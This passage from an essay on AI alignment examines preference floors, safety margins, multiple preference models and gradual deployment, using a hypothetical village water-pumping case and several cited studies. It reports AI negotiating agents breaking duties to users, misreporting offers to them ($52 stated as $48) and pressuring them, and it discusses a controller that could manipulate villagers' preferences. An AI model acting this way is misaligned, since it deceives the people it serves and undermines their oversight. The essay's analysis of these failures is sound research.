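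Designers can also leave people out by accident. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests consulting a representative group when designers can't ask everyone, and appointing others to speak for small children and animals. A sample works well for estimating an average but poorly for finding the people who would lose. If a policy would harm 100 people in a city of a million, a random sample of 1,000 residents has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Everyone in the sample could then be above the floor while all 100 fall below it.

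Preferences also change, sometimes within a single negotiation. In 30% of the situations in Liu's test, the user tightened the limit partway through, so an agent that kept to the old one could make a deal the user no longer wanted. More generally, 48% of the agreements reached by 17 models broke at least one duty to the user, such as respecting the limit, asking for approval or keeping a secret. A policy that runs for decades would need its floors updated many times.

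But if the controller uses updated preferences, it has a reason to change them. In the water example, it could persuade the villagers that a dry riverbed is useful as a sports ground. If they come to value heavy pumping, the model 4a becomes accurate, and pumping at 10 passes the floor. Using only everyone's initial preferences would remove this incentive, but it would also ignore people who change their minds for good reasons. Designers could require a policy to pass the floor under both the old and the new preferences. That would allow fewer policies, and it still wouldn't help people who, before the system started, were persuaded to expect little.

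Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a more basic difficulty. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common measure. Suppose heavy pumping would prevent floods but also wash away the village's old burial ground. The villagers may be unable to say how many dry winters would make up for the graves. Assigning each outcome a single utility number settles the question for them and implies that some number of dry winters is enough.

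Without a common measure, "no worse off" and "at least as well off" are different requirements. If the villagers can't compare a policy with the status quo, they aren't worse off under it, but they aren't at least as well off either. A floor that requires "no worse off" would allow the loss of the graves, while one that requires "at least as well off" would prevent it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention ranges of utility as one way to represent such cases. If the graves are worth between 2 and 50 units, a policy that brings the village 10 units of other benefits passes at the low end of the range and fails at the high end, so somebody has to decide which end to use.

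People can also care about how a decision is made. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and a statistical bargaining program in the same trading game. People made concessions out of fairness, the language models accepted most offers, and the program often refused offers to get more. These differences could exist even when total gains were similar, so a preference model that records only final payoffs would miss them.

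### Margins and floors for several models

The simplest protection against errors is a safety margin, which requires everyone's calculated utility to exceed the floor by some amount. In the earlier search example, a margin of 1 unit would cut the proportion of bad policies that pass three independent checks from 4 in 1,000 to about 12 in a million. If the checks share all their errors, the proportion falls from 16% to 2.3%. But a policy that truly leaves everyone 1 unit better off would then pass each check only half the time, and would pass ten independent checks only about once in a thousand times.

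A margin doesn't compensate for the term missing from the village's model. The faulty model predicts a gain of 40 for the village when the pumps run at intensity 10, so that policy would satisfy even a margin of 39. The margin can even increase the harm, because it applies to the farms as well. If every stakeholder must gain at least 5 units, the pumps must run at intensity 5 or more for the farms to gain enough, and at 5 the village already loses 5 units. With the correct model, no intensity gives the village 5 units, so no policy would pass.

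Designers could instead keep several plausible models of each stakeholder and require the floor to hold under all of them. Suppose they aren't sure whether heavy pumping harms the village, and keep both 4a and 4a − a². Under the second model, the floor limits the intensity to 4. If the solver also uses the less favourable model to measure the village's gains, Nash's rule gives an intensity of 3, the same as with the correct model.

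Averaging the two models is riskier. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI uncertain about people's utilities should maximize the *expected* product of their gains, minus a penalty for the effort of computing it. If the two village models are equally likely and the penalty is zero, the expected product is 2a² × (4a − a²/2), which peaks at a = 6. If heavy pumping does cause damage, the village ends up at −12.

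| Method | Intensity | Village's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, faulty model only | 10 | −60 |
| Nash, average of both models, no floor | 6 | −12 |
| Satisficer choosing at random, faulty model | 5.5 on average | −15 on average |
| Nash, average of both models, floor under each | 4 | 0 |
| Nash, floor and gains by the less favourable model | 3 | 3 |
| Satisficer with least change, faulty model | 1 | 3 |
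| A third model in which any pumping hurts the village | 0 | 0 |

Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models can predict what people would agree to. In one of their 240 cases, an AI has to decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules did poorly on those cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computing. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the test doesn't show that the people affected would have agreed.

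Requiring the floor to hold under several models protects the village only if one of those models is close to the truth. If the designers had kept 4a and 4a − a²/2, the cautious version of Nash's rule would still have picked 6. The designers could include more models, but each extra model can only reduce the number of policies that pass. The last row of the table adds a model in which the village loses from any pumping. Only a = 0 then satisfies every model, so the village continues to flood.

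The problem grows with the number of stakeholders. Suppose a good policy faces 1,000 stakeholders, and for each there is an independent 1% chance that one of their plausible models wrongly objects. The policy would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of passing. Designers could ignore very unlikely models, for example by requiring the floor to hold with 95% probability. But if they had given the village's true model a probability of only 4%, the controller could pump at 10. No probability threshold avoids both mistakes, so better information about people's preferences would help more than a more cautious formula.

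Proofs can sometimes bound the damage from bad data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) considers several agents that learn from people's comparisons when somebody has corrupted less than half of the data. It proves a bound on how much the agents could gain in total by each departing from the learned policy. One term in the bound grows with the number of agents and the corrupted share, and exponentially with the length of the task. The result concerns whether agents would stick to a joint policy, so it does not guarantee anyone a floor. The bound may also be too loose to be useful for long tasks.

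### Better questions, review and reversible steps

The elicitors in davidad's 2022 design search for futures that people would hate, so they are a good way to find the term missing from the village's preference model. They would quickly propose pumping at 10, the villagers would object to an empty river, and somebody would correct the model before the pumps ran. This works when people can recognize a bad result from a description. It would fail if the world model didn't predict the dry riverbed, or if the AI searching for bad futures missed the same things as the AI that wrote the preference models.

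Better elicitation can also increase the gains. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, in a symmetric bargain between two people, refining their values beforehand raises both people's expected payoffs. Suppose two towns plan to share a reservoir equally, and each values its half at 0.5. On reflection, one town finds that 80% of the reservoir's value to it comes from summer water, and the other finds the same about winter water. If each takes the water from its preferred season, both get 0.8. Stakeholders therefore have a selfish reason to answer the extra questions.

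Human review should catch some of the remaining errors, because villagers can object to a dry river without a utility function. But reviewers also reject good proposals. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an AI that only advised them, but groups made the largest total gains when the AI negotiated by itself. People had often ignored the AI's advice or altered it to fit cautious social norms. The payoffs were known, so these changes counted as losses. When the preference models are doubtful, the same changes might be corrections that a designer wants, and the designer can't tell from the total gains which they are.

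Reviewers also depend on what the AI reports. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or unfairly pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. One agent, for example, reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. The users couldn't see the negotiation. Stakeholders who review a bargain between preference models would be in a similar position unless they could check the forecasts independently.

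Starting small lets the designers check their model against the village's actual gains. The faulty model would predict a gain of 4 units when the pumps run at 1 and 8 when they run at 2, but the village would actually gain 3 and then 4. The shortfalls of 1 and 4 reveal the missing a² while the village is still well above its floor. If monthly measurements of the village's welfare had random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the designers couldn't be sure of the first shortfall after one month, but nine months of data would put it three standard errors from zero.

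Gradual deployment is less useful when harm takes years to appear, or when it starts suddenly above some level. The trial also has to be reversible, and reversing it can become harder the longer it goes well. If the towns double in size because they now have enough water, switching off the pumps would leave them worse off than if the pumps had never run.
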